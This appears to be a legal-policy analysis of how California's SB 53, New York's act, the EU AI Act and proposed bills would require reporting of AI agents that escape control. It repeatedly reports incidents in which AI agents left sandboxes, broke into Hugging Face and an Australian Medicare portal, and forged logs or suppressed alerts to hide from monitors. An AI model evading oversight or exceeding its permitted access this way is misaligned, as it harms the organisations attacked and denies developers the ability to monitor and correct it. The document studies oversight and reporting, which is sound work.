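Lawyers' summaries of SB 53 differ on who must report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that large frontier developers must report, while the National Law Review wrote that all frontier developers must.

The National Law Review is right that SB 53's reporting duty is not limited to large developers. The California Legislature's final text applies it to "a frontier developer", without the word "large", and a California Assembly committee also said it applies to "any frontier model developer". The confusion probably comes from the section on penalties, which covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report has broken the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it.

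New York's act has the same structure, according to the provisions reproduced by IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. It fines large developers up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for each later one.

Davis Wright Tremaine's summary also leaves out the deception category. A small developer whose model had deceived its monitors could read the summary and wrongly conclude that the event wasn't reportable and that the duty didn't apply to a company of its size.

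A small developer might still face consequences under other laws. California's Attorney General could argue that failing to report is an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which he has already used against OpenAI. The developer would probably reply that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large companies. No court has decided the question.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. That exception could matter if an agent escaped during secret government work.

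### Which models count as a developer's own

A frontier developer has to report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If OpenAI's security staff found an agent in their network that ran on an Anthropic model, OpenAI would have no more duty to report it than any other victim.

The phrase is easy to apply while a model runs on its developer's own servers. It becomes harder once somebody else has the weights.

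**Open-weight models.** SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights fits that definition, and nothing in the act says the model stops being the developer's when someone else downloads a copy. If a user lost control of a copy and it killed someone, the developer would probably have to report the incident after discovering it. But the developer would have no logs from that copy. Large developers must publish a description of how they identify critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require them to search for incidents involving copies they don't control.

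The duty may rarely apply to open-weight models, since only OpenAI and xAI were on the Institute for Law & AI's January list. The EU's lower threshold is likely to cover more of them. The AI Act relaxes some rules for open-source models, but providers must still report serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk.

**Modified models.** Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes it, and someone else uses another 10^23 to remove its safeguards. SB 53 counts the original training together with later modifications, so the altered model still appears to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computation, and the person who removed the safeguards used only about 0.05% of the total. That person probably has no duty to report. The original developer may have one, unless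 it can persuade a court that the altered model is no longer its own. In that case, probably nobody would have to report what the altered model did.

New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. A developer could make that argument if someone else had altered its model and a victim sued. The right gives the developer no clear reason to withhold a report, because the duty to report does not depend on who was at fault.

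Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of this, so the original provider would normally remain the only company with a reporting duty. The provider might argue that it is not responsible for an altered copy, but Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's "use", which could include the use of a modified version.

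**Stolen weights.** A thief who copies a model has not trained it, so the thief is not a frontier developer under the state laws. The duty to report stays with the original developer, which may not know where the copy is. Those laws include a category for unauthorised access to weights, which shows that the legislatures had theft in mind. In the EU, the duty stays with the provider that placed the model on the market. If the stolen model had never been on the EU market, the provider could argue that the Act doesn't apply.

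**Unreleased models.** The same argument can be made when an unreleased model escapes. Herbosch and Bastians think that the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack could not have triggered an EU report on its own. OpenAI released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. They think that Sol probably brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report.

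SB 53 covers unreleased models, but only above its computing threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* points out that public data do not show whether the internal model was above it. The institute also expects more efficient training to produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. A fixed threshold would then miss more and more of the models that can do serious damage.

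**Foreign developers.** A developer's location affects enforcement more than the duty to report. A Chinese company might have to report to New York about its open-weight frontier model if a stranger's copy ran on a server in the state, but the Attorney General would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States. The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, so the AI Office should have someone to contact.

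### The likely first observer in each case

The table shows who would probably notice the agent first in each of the five test cases. A "yes" for the developer assumes that the event meets the legal definition and that the law covers the model.

| Case | Likely first observer | Must the observer report it? | Must the observer tell the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent outside its sandbox | The developer's staff, or a contractor running the test | Developer: yes. Contractor: no | Contractor: only if its contract requires it |
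| 2. Agent in a company's network | The company's security staff | No | No |
| 3. Agent paying for its own server | The hosting firm | No | No |
| 4. Traces on a public website | Researchers or the site's operator | No | No |
| 5. Copied weights running elsewhere | The developer, if its logs show the copying; otherwise a hosting firm or researcher | Developer: yes. Others: no | No |

The contractor in case 1 is realistic, since a contractor ran the tests that led to Anthropic's three break-ins. A contractor may notice an escape before the developer does, but SB 53 does not require it to report the escape because it did not train the model.

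In case 2, the victim may not know whom to tell. Hugging Face could not have known to warn OpenAI while it did not know whose agents they were. A duty to tell the developer would not have helped at that stage, but a duty to tell an authority might have, if the authority had then asked the main developers to check their logs.

The hosting firm in case 3 has a better chance of reaching the right company, because the model's files are on the firm's machine. SB 53 requires a frontier developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact it. The firm could use this to send a warning, but the act does not require the developer to answer. Some hosting firms, such as Google's cloud business, belong to companies that also train models. Such a company would have to report under the state laws only if the agent ran on one of its own models.

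The researchers in case 4 are also free to say nothing, or to publish their findings before telling anyone. Neither the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DseWiki nor the people who ran the site had a duty to report them.

Case 5 is hard for outsiders to recognise because a stolen copy may behave exactly like a legitimate one. A hosting firm may see an agent using a lot of hardware without realising that its customer has no right to the model. The developer is most likely to recognise a theft, if its own logs recorded it.

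An ordinary user could also be the first to see a rogue agent. A programmer might find that a coding agent has opened an account on an outside server, which the task did not require. The programmer knows which product it was and can usually contact the developer, but neither state's act requires the programmer to do so.

### Users of high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act requires some users to report. Article 26(5) applies to "deployers", the companies and public bodies that use a high-risk AI system in their work. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately and then the authority.

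The duty to notify the provider applies to all deployers of high-risk systems, according to Agent Liability EU's unofficial summary, *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide*. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that the Commission also wrote its draft guidance on serious incidents partly for deployers.

The part about risk is unusual because it can require a deployer to give notice before anyone has been harmed. If a company's recruitment agent began logging in to applicants' private accounts, the company might have to warn the provider straight away, without first working out whether the intrusions were a serious incident.

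But this would not help in any of the five cases as described, because the duty covers only high-risk systems that the deployer itself is using. A hospital with a high-risk diagnostic system would not have to give notice under Article 26(5) if it found a stranger's agent in its network. The duty will also take practical effect later because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

### Voluntary reports to California and New York

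Developers and members of the public in California can now report critical safety incidents confidentially through a link or QR code on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

There is no public evidence of how much the Cal OES reporting mechanism has been used. Cal OES does not appear to have published a count, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised annual summary of incidents. The summary will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, and the office may choose not to review reports from the public. A low number in the first summary could mean that few people reported anything or that Cal OES did not review their reports.

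The portal is also a poor fit for sightings. SB 53 created it for critical safety incidents, and a reporter must explain why the event qualifies as one. A hosting firm that finds a harmless agent paying for its own server has no good reason to give. The firm could still submit a report, since the act does not penalise members of the public for reporting events that fall short of the definition. Several such reports might help Cal OES notice a pattern.

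Even if Cal OES took such a report seriously, the company able to stop the agent might not hear about it. The act allows the office and the Attorney General to send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include developers. Someone who knows which developer is involved should also contact it directly.

New York's act requires a similar reporting mechanism for the public once it takes effect.

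### The EU's complaint and whistleblower tools

Help Net Security describes three channels that the AI Office has set up, but none was designed for a stranger who has seen a rogue agent.

Individuals and organisations that suspect a breach of the AI Act can use the general complaints tool, but they must identify themselves. The tool excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, including their duty to report serious incidents. A researcher therefore could not use it to complain that OpenAI had illegally failed to report an escaped agent.

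A separate channel takes complaints about those duties, but only from "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on another company's general-purpose model. A downstream provider could complain, for example, that the model's provider had concealed a serious incident. It must give reasons and sign the complaint, which may be awkward when its product depends on the provider it is accusing. A company that an agent has attacked can't use this channel unless it also builds on the model.

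The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors. They can report anonymously and answer the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This makes it the most useful of the three for an engineer who has seen an escape in the logs, or for the outside tester in case 1. The hosting firm in case 3 and the researchers in case 4 would normally have no professional connection to the provider.

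An outsider could instead try to persuade the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Article 90 allows the panel to do this if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. But the alert must include the provider's contact details, so the panel couldn't easily send one about an agent whose model provider is unknown. Anyone can also write to the AI Office informally, though the Office would have no specific duty to respond.

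### What protects an employee who reports

A developer's employees are the people most likely to know about an escape that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects them from retaliation in some circumstances, adding to the protection they already had under California's general whistleblower law.

Any employee is protected when they tell a government agency about a suspected violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law. An engineer who thinks an agent forged its logs and the company should have reported it may therefore be protected even if a court later decides that the event was not a critical safety incident.

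SB 53 also lets "covered employees" report a danger even when no law has been broken. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include most staff whose work relates to AI safety, or only a small team that handles catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies.

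The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold for mass harm applies here too. An employee who reports a harmless escape may struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that it is that dangerous. But the whistleblower rules apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below 10^26 operations, so an employee could be protected for warning about a smaller model even when the company has no duty to report it.

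SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. For a danger that breaks no law, it protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list omits Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

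According to the Institute for Law & AI, these protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, though a court might treat someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract as an employee. The institute also notes that the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee may be a stronger deterrent, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating. New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors as well as employees, and the institute says it protects reports of a significant danger to even one person.

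## When the deadlines start and what a report contains

The day that starts the reporting deadline depends on the law. Engineers at a frontier developer might notice an escaped model one day, recognise it as their own a few days later, and decide after weeks of analysis that the law requires a report. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53's deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the final text counts from the day the developer discovers the incident.

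### Each deadline and its trigger

| Rule | Deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has |
| California and New York, emergencies | 24 hours | The developer discovers that someone could soon die or be badly hurt because of a critical safety incident |
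| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | The same |

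New York's negotiators rejected a push to extend the state's reporting deadline to as many as 15 days, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. The governor's approval message, which they quote, counts the 72 hours only from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. According to IRMI's restatement of the amended act, the 72 hours can also start from a reasonable belief that one occurred, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion.

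The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. It seems to be the provision best suited to a dangerous rogue agent, but it applies only if the developer has discovered that "a critical safety incident" poses the danger. Three of the four categories of incident require harm that has already happened. If an agent were about to interfere with a hospital's ventilators but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have to give the warning only if the event fitted the deception category.

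The Act requires a provider that has not signed the EU AI Office's Code to report "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days. The Code sets deadlines for signatories and allows extra time in "exceptional circumstances". Weekends probably count towards the incident deadlines, because the Code gives those in days but gives the deadline for sharing an updated Model Report in business days. Signatories have twice as long to report a death as to report a cyberattack, perhaps because an attack can still be spreading while the company writes its report.

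### Discovery, attribution and legal judgement

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's staff notice traffic leaving a sandbox that should have no route out. On 3 March they trace the traffic to an agent running on one of the company's frontier models. On 5 March they find that the agent forged its logs to hide from the monitoring program and can break into well-defended systems. On 17 March the company's lawyers conclude that the incident meets every condition of the deception category.

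In California the deadline could be 18 March or 1 April, depending on when the developer discovered the incident. A developer would argue that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only on 17 March, when it knew that the event met the legal definition. Cal OES could answer that the company had discovered the incident by 3 March, when it knew that its agent was out, and that the lawyers only classified it later. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", but it allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, according to the California Legislature's text. This suggests that legislators expected companies to file first reports while they were still investigating. If the deadline depended on when the lawyers finished, a company could also gain time by reviewing the incident slowly. But the staff had no evidence of deception on 3 March, so the fairest starting point may be 5 March,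 which gives a deadline of 20 March.

New York's act is clearer here. The facts of 5 March are probably enough for a reasonable belief, and the report would then be due on 8 March, well before the lawyers finished. The developer could still dispute whether those facts supported a belief about catastrophic risk as well as deception.

If the agent had seriously breached another company's systems, a signatory of the EU's Code would also have until 8 March to report it, five days after learning that its model was involved. The Code applies even if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach.

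### The deadlines applied to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were active from 9 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It announced the incident on 21 July, as the Associated Press reported.

Cal OES has said that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold, and New York's act was not yet in force. The dates below assume that every rule applied and the incident qualified under each. The last column shows how much earlier the reports would have been due if OpenAI had recognised its agents on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure.

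| Deadline | Counted from attribution, 20 July | Counted from the victim's disclosure, 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour warning, if lives had been at risk | 21 July | 17 July |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 19 July |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 25 July | 21 July |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 31 July |

OpenAI's announcement came before every deadline in the middle column except the 24-hour one, which would have fallen on the same day. The European Commission had confirmed by 23 July that it had received a notification, so OpenAI also met the Code's five-day deadline if that notification was a full initial report. A public announcement does not fulfil a duty to report to an authority, but the authorities found out soon after OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

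No deadline covered the eleven days between the first recorded activity and the day OpenAI recognised its agents. Hugging Face's disclosure did not start a deadline, because the victim's knowledge doesn't count and OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own.

### Unattributed agents and weak monitoring

If nobody has traced an agent to a developer, no reporting deadline starts, however many people have seen the agent. The attack on RubyGems remained publicly unattributed from 11 May until 11 September. If OpenAI first learned of its role on 11 September and the attack had been reportable in California, the report would have been due on 26 September, more than four months after RubyGems closed to new users.

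An outsider may be able to trigger the reporting deadline by telling the developer about an incident. In case 3, where a hosting firm finds an agent on a rented server, the firm could send the developer the model's file names and a sample of the agent's activity. If those facts supported a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, New York's 72 hours would begin even if the developer would rather not investigate. On the facts of case 3, though, the developer would have nothing to report, because the agent has harmed nobody and deceived no developer. In case 4, one website might contain four groups of agents from four developers. Each developer would then have its own deadline, starting when it recognised its own agents.

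Poor monitoring postpones a deadline in the same way. A developer that keeps few logs, or doesn't read them, may discover an incident months late and still report it on time. According to CBS News, the California Attorney General has alleged that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. Staff who saw the signs and ignored them may have learned enough to start New York's clock, but staff who missed them would not have.

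An agent can cause the same delay by suppressing monitoring alerts, as OpenAI's internal agents allegedly could. If it succeeds, its conduct may meet much of the definition of the deception category and also keep the developer from discovering the incident, which would push back the report's deadline.

SB 53 gives large developers some reason to look for critical safety incidents, because they must comply with their own published frameworks for identifying them. A large developer that promised continuous monitoring but didn't read its alerts could therefore breach the act before any reporting deadline started. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so they can make their commitments vague enough to meet easily.

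### The Australian Medicare portal

The clearest example of late discovery is the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. local time on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California.

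The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found that the Medicare portal's public reporting interface would carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

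OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The unpublished material the agent saw included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of what the company described as billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. OpenAI told ITPro that between discovering the incident and notifying the agency, it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

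The agent's access went unreported for 12 weeks, almost eight before OpenAI had documented it and about four afterwards. None of the deadlines would have shortened the first period. If the incident had qualified and the clock had started on 12 August, reports would have been due on 15 August under New York's act, on 17 August under the Code's entry for cybersecurity breaches, and on 27 August in California. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the last of these dates. Its explanation would be reasonable under a deadline that starts with a final determination, but weak under one that starts with a reasonable belief.

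OpenAI sent the notice to an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, according to Information Age. Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. He also wants the government's investigation to establish why its own systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). For almost two months, then, there may have been no sighting by either the developer or the victim.

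A timely report in California would not necessarily have helped Australia. The developer reports to Cal OES, and SB 53 does not require it to warn the organisation attacked by its agent. Cal OES may pass reports to the federal government, but the act does not list foreign governments as recipients.

### What the report must say

California and New York both require their reporting forms to ask for four things:

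- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could complete this in a page. Neither list includes the model's name, the cause, the victim's identity, whether the agent is still running, or the technical traces, such as account names and network addresses, that would help other companies recognise the same agent. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late, but it contained more about how the agent got in than either act expressly requires. The state offices could ask for more, because the statutes set out what the form must include but do not expressly limit it to those items.

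*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California needs to ensure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. It also lists how incident information is sorted by urgency among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

Signatories to the EU's Code must report much more, in stages. The initial report covers the start and end dates, the harm and its victim, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and anything the company recommends that the authorities do. If an agent were still loose, a signatory could recommend that the AI Office warn hosting firms. The root cause analysis can come later. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.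 In the two states, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

The Code also lets a signatory send an incomplete report if it records what it does not yet know. This makes a short deadline workable, because a company would rarely finish its investigation within five days.

### Who may read it

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may share reports within government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, but it may choose whether to weigh these risks.

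In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the authorities to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive.

Keeping reports secret makes it easier for a company to admit a security failure, and a published report could show other attackers how to repeat the attack. But secrecy also means that the hosting firm or website operator most likely to encounter the agent next cannot read the report and may have to rely on an authority to issue a warning.

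Both states also let a developer comply with a federal rule instead, if the rule's reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter and a state office has designated it. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of its federal report at the same time. California's provision, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, has no such requirement, so Cal OES might never receive a report about an incident that the developer had lawfully reported to the federal government.

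The public will see annual summaries instead. Cal OES must produce one each year from 1 January 2027 and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. New York's first is due from 1 January 2028. Both states' summaries must anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. There are only a few frontier developers, so almost any detail could identify the company involved, and the summaries may contain little more than counts. A rogue agent sighted in January 2027 might first appear in the following year's California summary, as one incident among several.

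### Penalties for not reporting

In both states, only large frontier developers face fines. California's limit is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's governor negotiated that state's limits down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Berman and Oberfield.

Fines in the EU can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer in the two states, could therefore be fined up to €15 million in the EU and up to $1 million for a first violation in either state. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while the state maximums would not change.

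A large developer might well consider $1 million a small price for keeping an embarrassing escape quiet. Its greater risk is probably that an employee or a lawsuit later reveals the concealment, which damages its reputation or supports a claim under another law. A developer that failed to notice its agent's escape has missed no reporting deadline, so any fine would have to rest on another duty, such as compliance with its own framework.

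### Summaries of risk from internal use

Under SB 53, a sighting might also reach Cal OES without meeting the definition of a critical safety incident. Large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. Cal OES accepts them through the same portal as incident reports. New York's act has a similar duty, but the New York office must agree to any alternative schedule.

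Several of the agents of 2026 escaped during internal use, including the one that entered the Medicare portal. SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. A developer that assessed this risk honestly after an escape would have good reason to discuss the escape, even if it had injured nobody and involved no deception.

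However, the act requires a summary of an assessment, not a list of events. A developer could write that it had reviewed its containment measures and judged the remaining risk acceptable, without describing the escape that prompted the review. If the developer judged that the escape had no bearing on catastrophic risk, it might leave the escape out. If it made no new assessment that quarter, it might have nothing to send.

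SB 53 limits how much a developer can leave out, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would probably breach this rule if it wrote in a summary that no agent had ever left the sandbox when it knew otherwise, but probably not if it only failed to mention a minor escape.

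The developer's own escaped agent in case 1 is the most likely of the five test cases to appear in a summary. The agents in cases 2 and 4 could appear if a developer traced them to its own internal testing, as OpenAI eventually did with the agents on DseWiki. The model copy in case 5 might also appear if it escaped during internal work. The agent in case 3 runs on a model that somebody else downloaded, so it isn't part of the developer's internal use.

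Even a candid summary could arrive late. If a developer reported at the end of each calendar quarter, Cal OES would learn of a 9 July escape around 30 September, almost two months after the 15-day deadline in the Hugging Face example. The information might then stay within Cal OES, which must restrict these summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The provision that lets Cal OES share incident reports with the rest of government does not mention the summaries. New York's office, by contrast, may pass them to other government bodies.

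## Proposals to widen the reporting duties

Since the attack on Hugging Face, legislators, lawyers and OpenAI have proposed changes to the reporting laws. Their proposals differ most on whether a developer should have to report an escape that has harmed nobody. An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to report incidents even if they caused no harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

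### The definition in SB 1047

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in June 2024 (*SB 1047*, 2024). Legislators amended the bill again before the veto, so the final wording may differ in places.

In the June version, developers had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to a new state office. The term covered four kinds of event, almost the same as those in New York's first definition. They included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and a critical failure of controls. Three of the four did not require injury or deception.

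However, an event counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a serious crime that a model committed autonomously. The damage total could include several related attacks on infrastructure, which SB 53's "single incident" wording may not allow.

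Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion because there were several ways to trigger its reporting duty. At least two of the bill's four kinds of reportable event fit, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack a real company and the sandbox failed to contain them. Neither requires deciding whether the forged logs were deceptive.

The condition on risk is harder to meet. Wiener could argue that hundreds of agents with their safety filters off were more likely to cause a disaster on the open internet than inside a sandbox. OpenAI could argue against reporting on the grounds that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. SB 1047 also required the incident itself to increase the danger, whereas an event can qualify under SB 53's deception category by revealing a danger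 that already existed. Wiener would probably be right that the escape increased the danger, because it let the agents reach systems they could have damaged.

The June version also required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could attribute a model's actions to it. None of the other proposals addresses unattributed agents as directly. An identifying mark in an agent's web requests, for example, might have led RubyGems to OpenAI in May instead of September. A mark would help less with an open-weight model, because whoever runs a copy could remove it.

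### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four categories of critical safety incident as the state laws, but it would not require an injury for two of them, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and "loss of control of such model". The catastrophe and deception categories are unchanged.

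This would make case 5 simple, because the developer would have to report the copied weights whether a burglar, an employee or the model had taken them. Case 1 would probably be reportable too. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the developer in case 1 could argue that it still had control of the model because it could shut the agent down, and that only the sandbox had failed. The better answer is that a model acting where its developer meant to keep it out has escaped at least part of that control. Anthropic would have a stronger argument that it hadn't lost control in its three break-ins, since its models were attacking what they had been told were test targets and a contractor had left the connection open.

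Case 3 is less clear. A developer that published its weights deliberately gave up control of every copy, so it is odd to say that the developer lost control when one copy started renting a server. The user who set up that copy may have lost control of it, but the developer would have to report this only if it found out. In case 4, the answer depends on what the agents were allowed to do. OpenAI had given the DseWiki agents limited internet access, and it could say that they misused this access without leaving its control.

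Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a report 30 days late might cost $30 million. Unlike the state laws, the bill would apply these fines to small frontier developers as well as large ones. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and could require more details than the bill's minimum.

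The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models below the threshold.

The bill also has a clause that would override state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as its targets. The clause would stop states from imposing their own incident reporting duties on frontier developers, so New York's new office would probably lose its power to add requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

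### Reporting what changes the public's understanding

Arnold and Llerena propose a principle rather than a list of events, under which developers should report the information "most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". They suggest reporting events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Events involving loss of control or deception would qualify, but so would other events. At a minimum, they would have developers report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results.

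Cases 1 and 5 clearly qualify because each involves a security failure. Cases 2 and 4 would qualify if the agents did something unexpected or showed unusual skill. In case 3, the public would learn something new from the first agent to pay its own rent, but might not from the five-hundredth. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have a narrow rulemaking power to add new kinds of event and drop those they already understand.

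The principle would be hard to apply without such rules, because a developer would have to guess what would surprise people outside the company, who know much less than its engineers. The engineers may regard an escape as routine when the government has never heard of one like it. A published list of examples would make such cases easier to judge, and a company would find it harder to defend a decision not to report.

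Arnold and Llerena also propose giving authorities the power to investigate and to warn the public and vulnerable companies. A hosting firm could then learn from an earlier victim's experience what to look for.

### What OpenAI asked California to do

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made a different request eighteen days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

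OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defines these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout development, so that models cannot bypass a company's internal controls. Neither request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, mentions reporting to the state.

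Monitoring could still lead to more reports, because a developer that watches its models closely will discover incidents sooner, and discovery starts SB 53's deadline. But an incident would still have to fit one of the law's four existing categories to be reportable. If a monitor caught an agent breaking into another company without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would have found a "serious incident" but would have no duty to report it.

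Better monitoring might have caught the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, but it would not have shortened the four weeks OpenAI took to notify the Australian government after documenting the break-in. OpenAI published its request to California during those four weeks.

The definition is also narrow, because an agent must be able both to bypass someone else's security and to compromise confidential information. The DseWiki agents mostly edited pages open to everyone, so most of their activity would not count. In case 5, the stolen weights are the developer's own secret, not a third party's.

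### The five cases under each proposal

The table assumes that the law covers the developer and that the developer knows its model was involved.

| Case | SB 1047, June 2024 version | FRONTIER Act | Arnold and Llerena | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer finds its own agent outside the sandbox | Report, if the escape increased the risk of critical harm | Probably report | Report | Monitor, if the agent could breach others' systems; no new report |
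| 2. Company finds an agent in its network | Report, on the same condition | Probably report, if no user was directing the agent | Report, if the event is unexpected or shows advanced skill | Monitor, if the agent was in training or evaluation; no new report |
| 3. Hosting firm finds an agent on an open-weight model | Unlikely: little sign of critical harm | Unclear: the developer gave up control deliberately | Report while such agents are new | Nothing |
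| 4. Researchers find traces of many agents on a website | Unlikely, unless the traces show a serious danger | Unclear: depends on what access the agents had | Report, if the behaviour is unexpected | Nothing, if the site is open to all |
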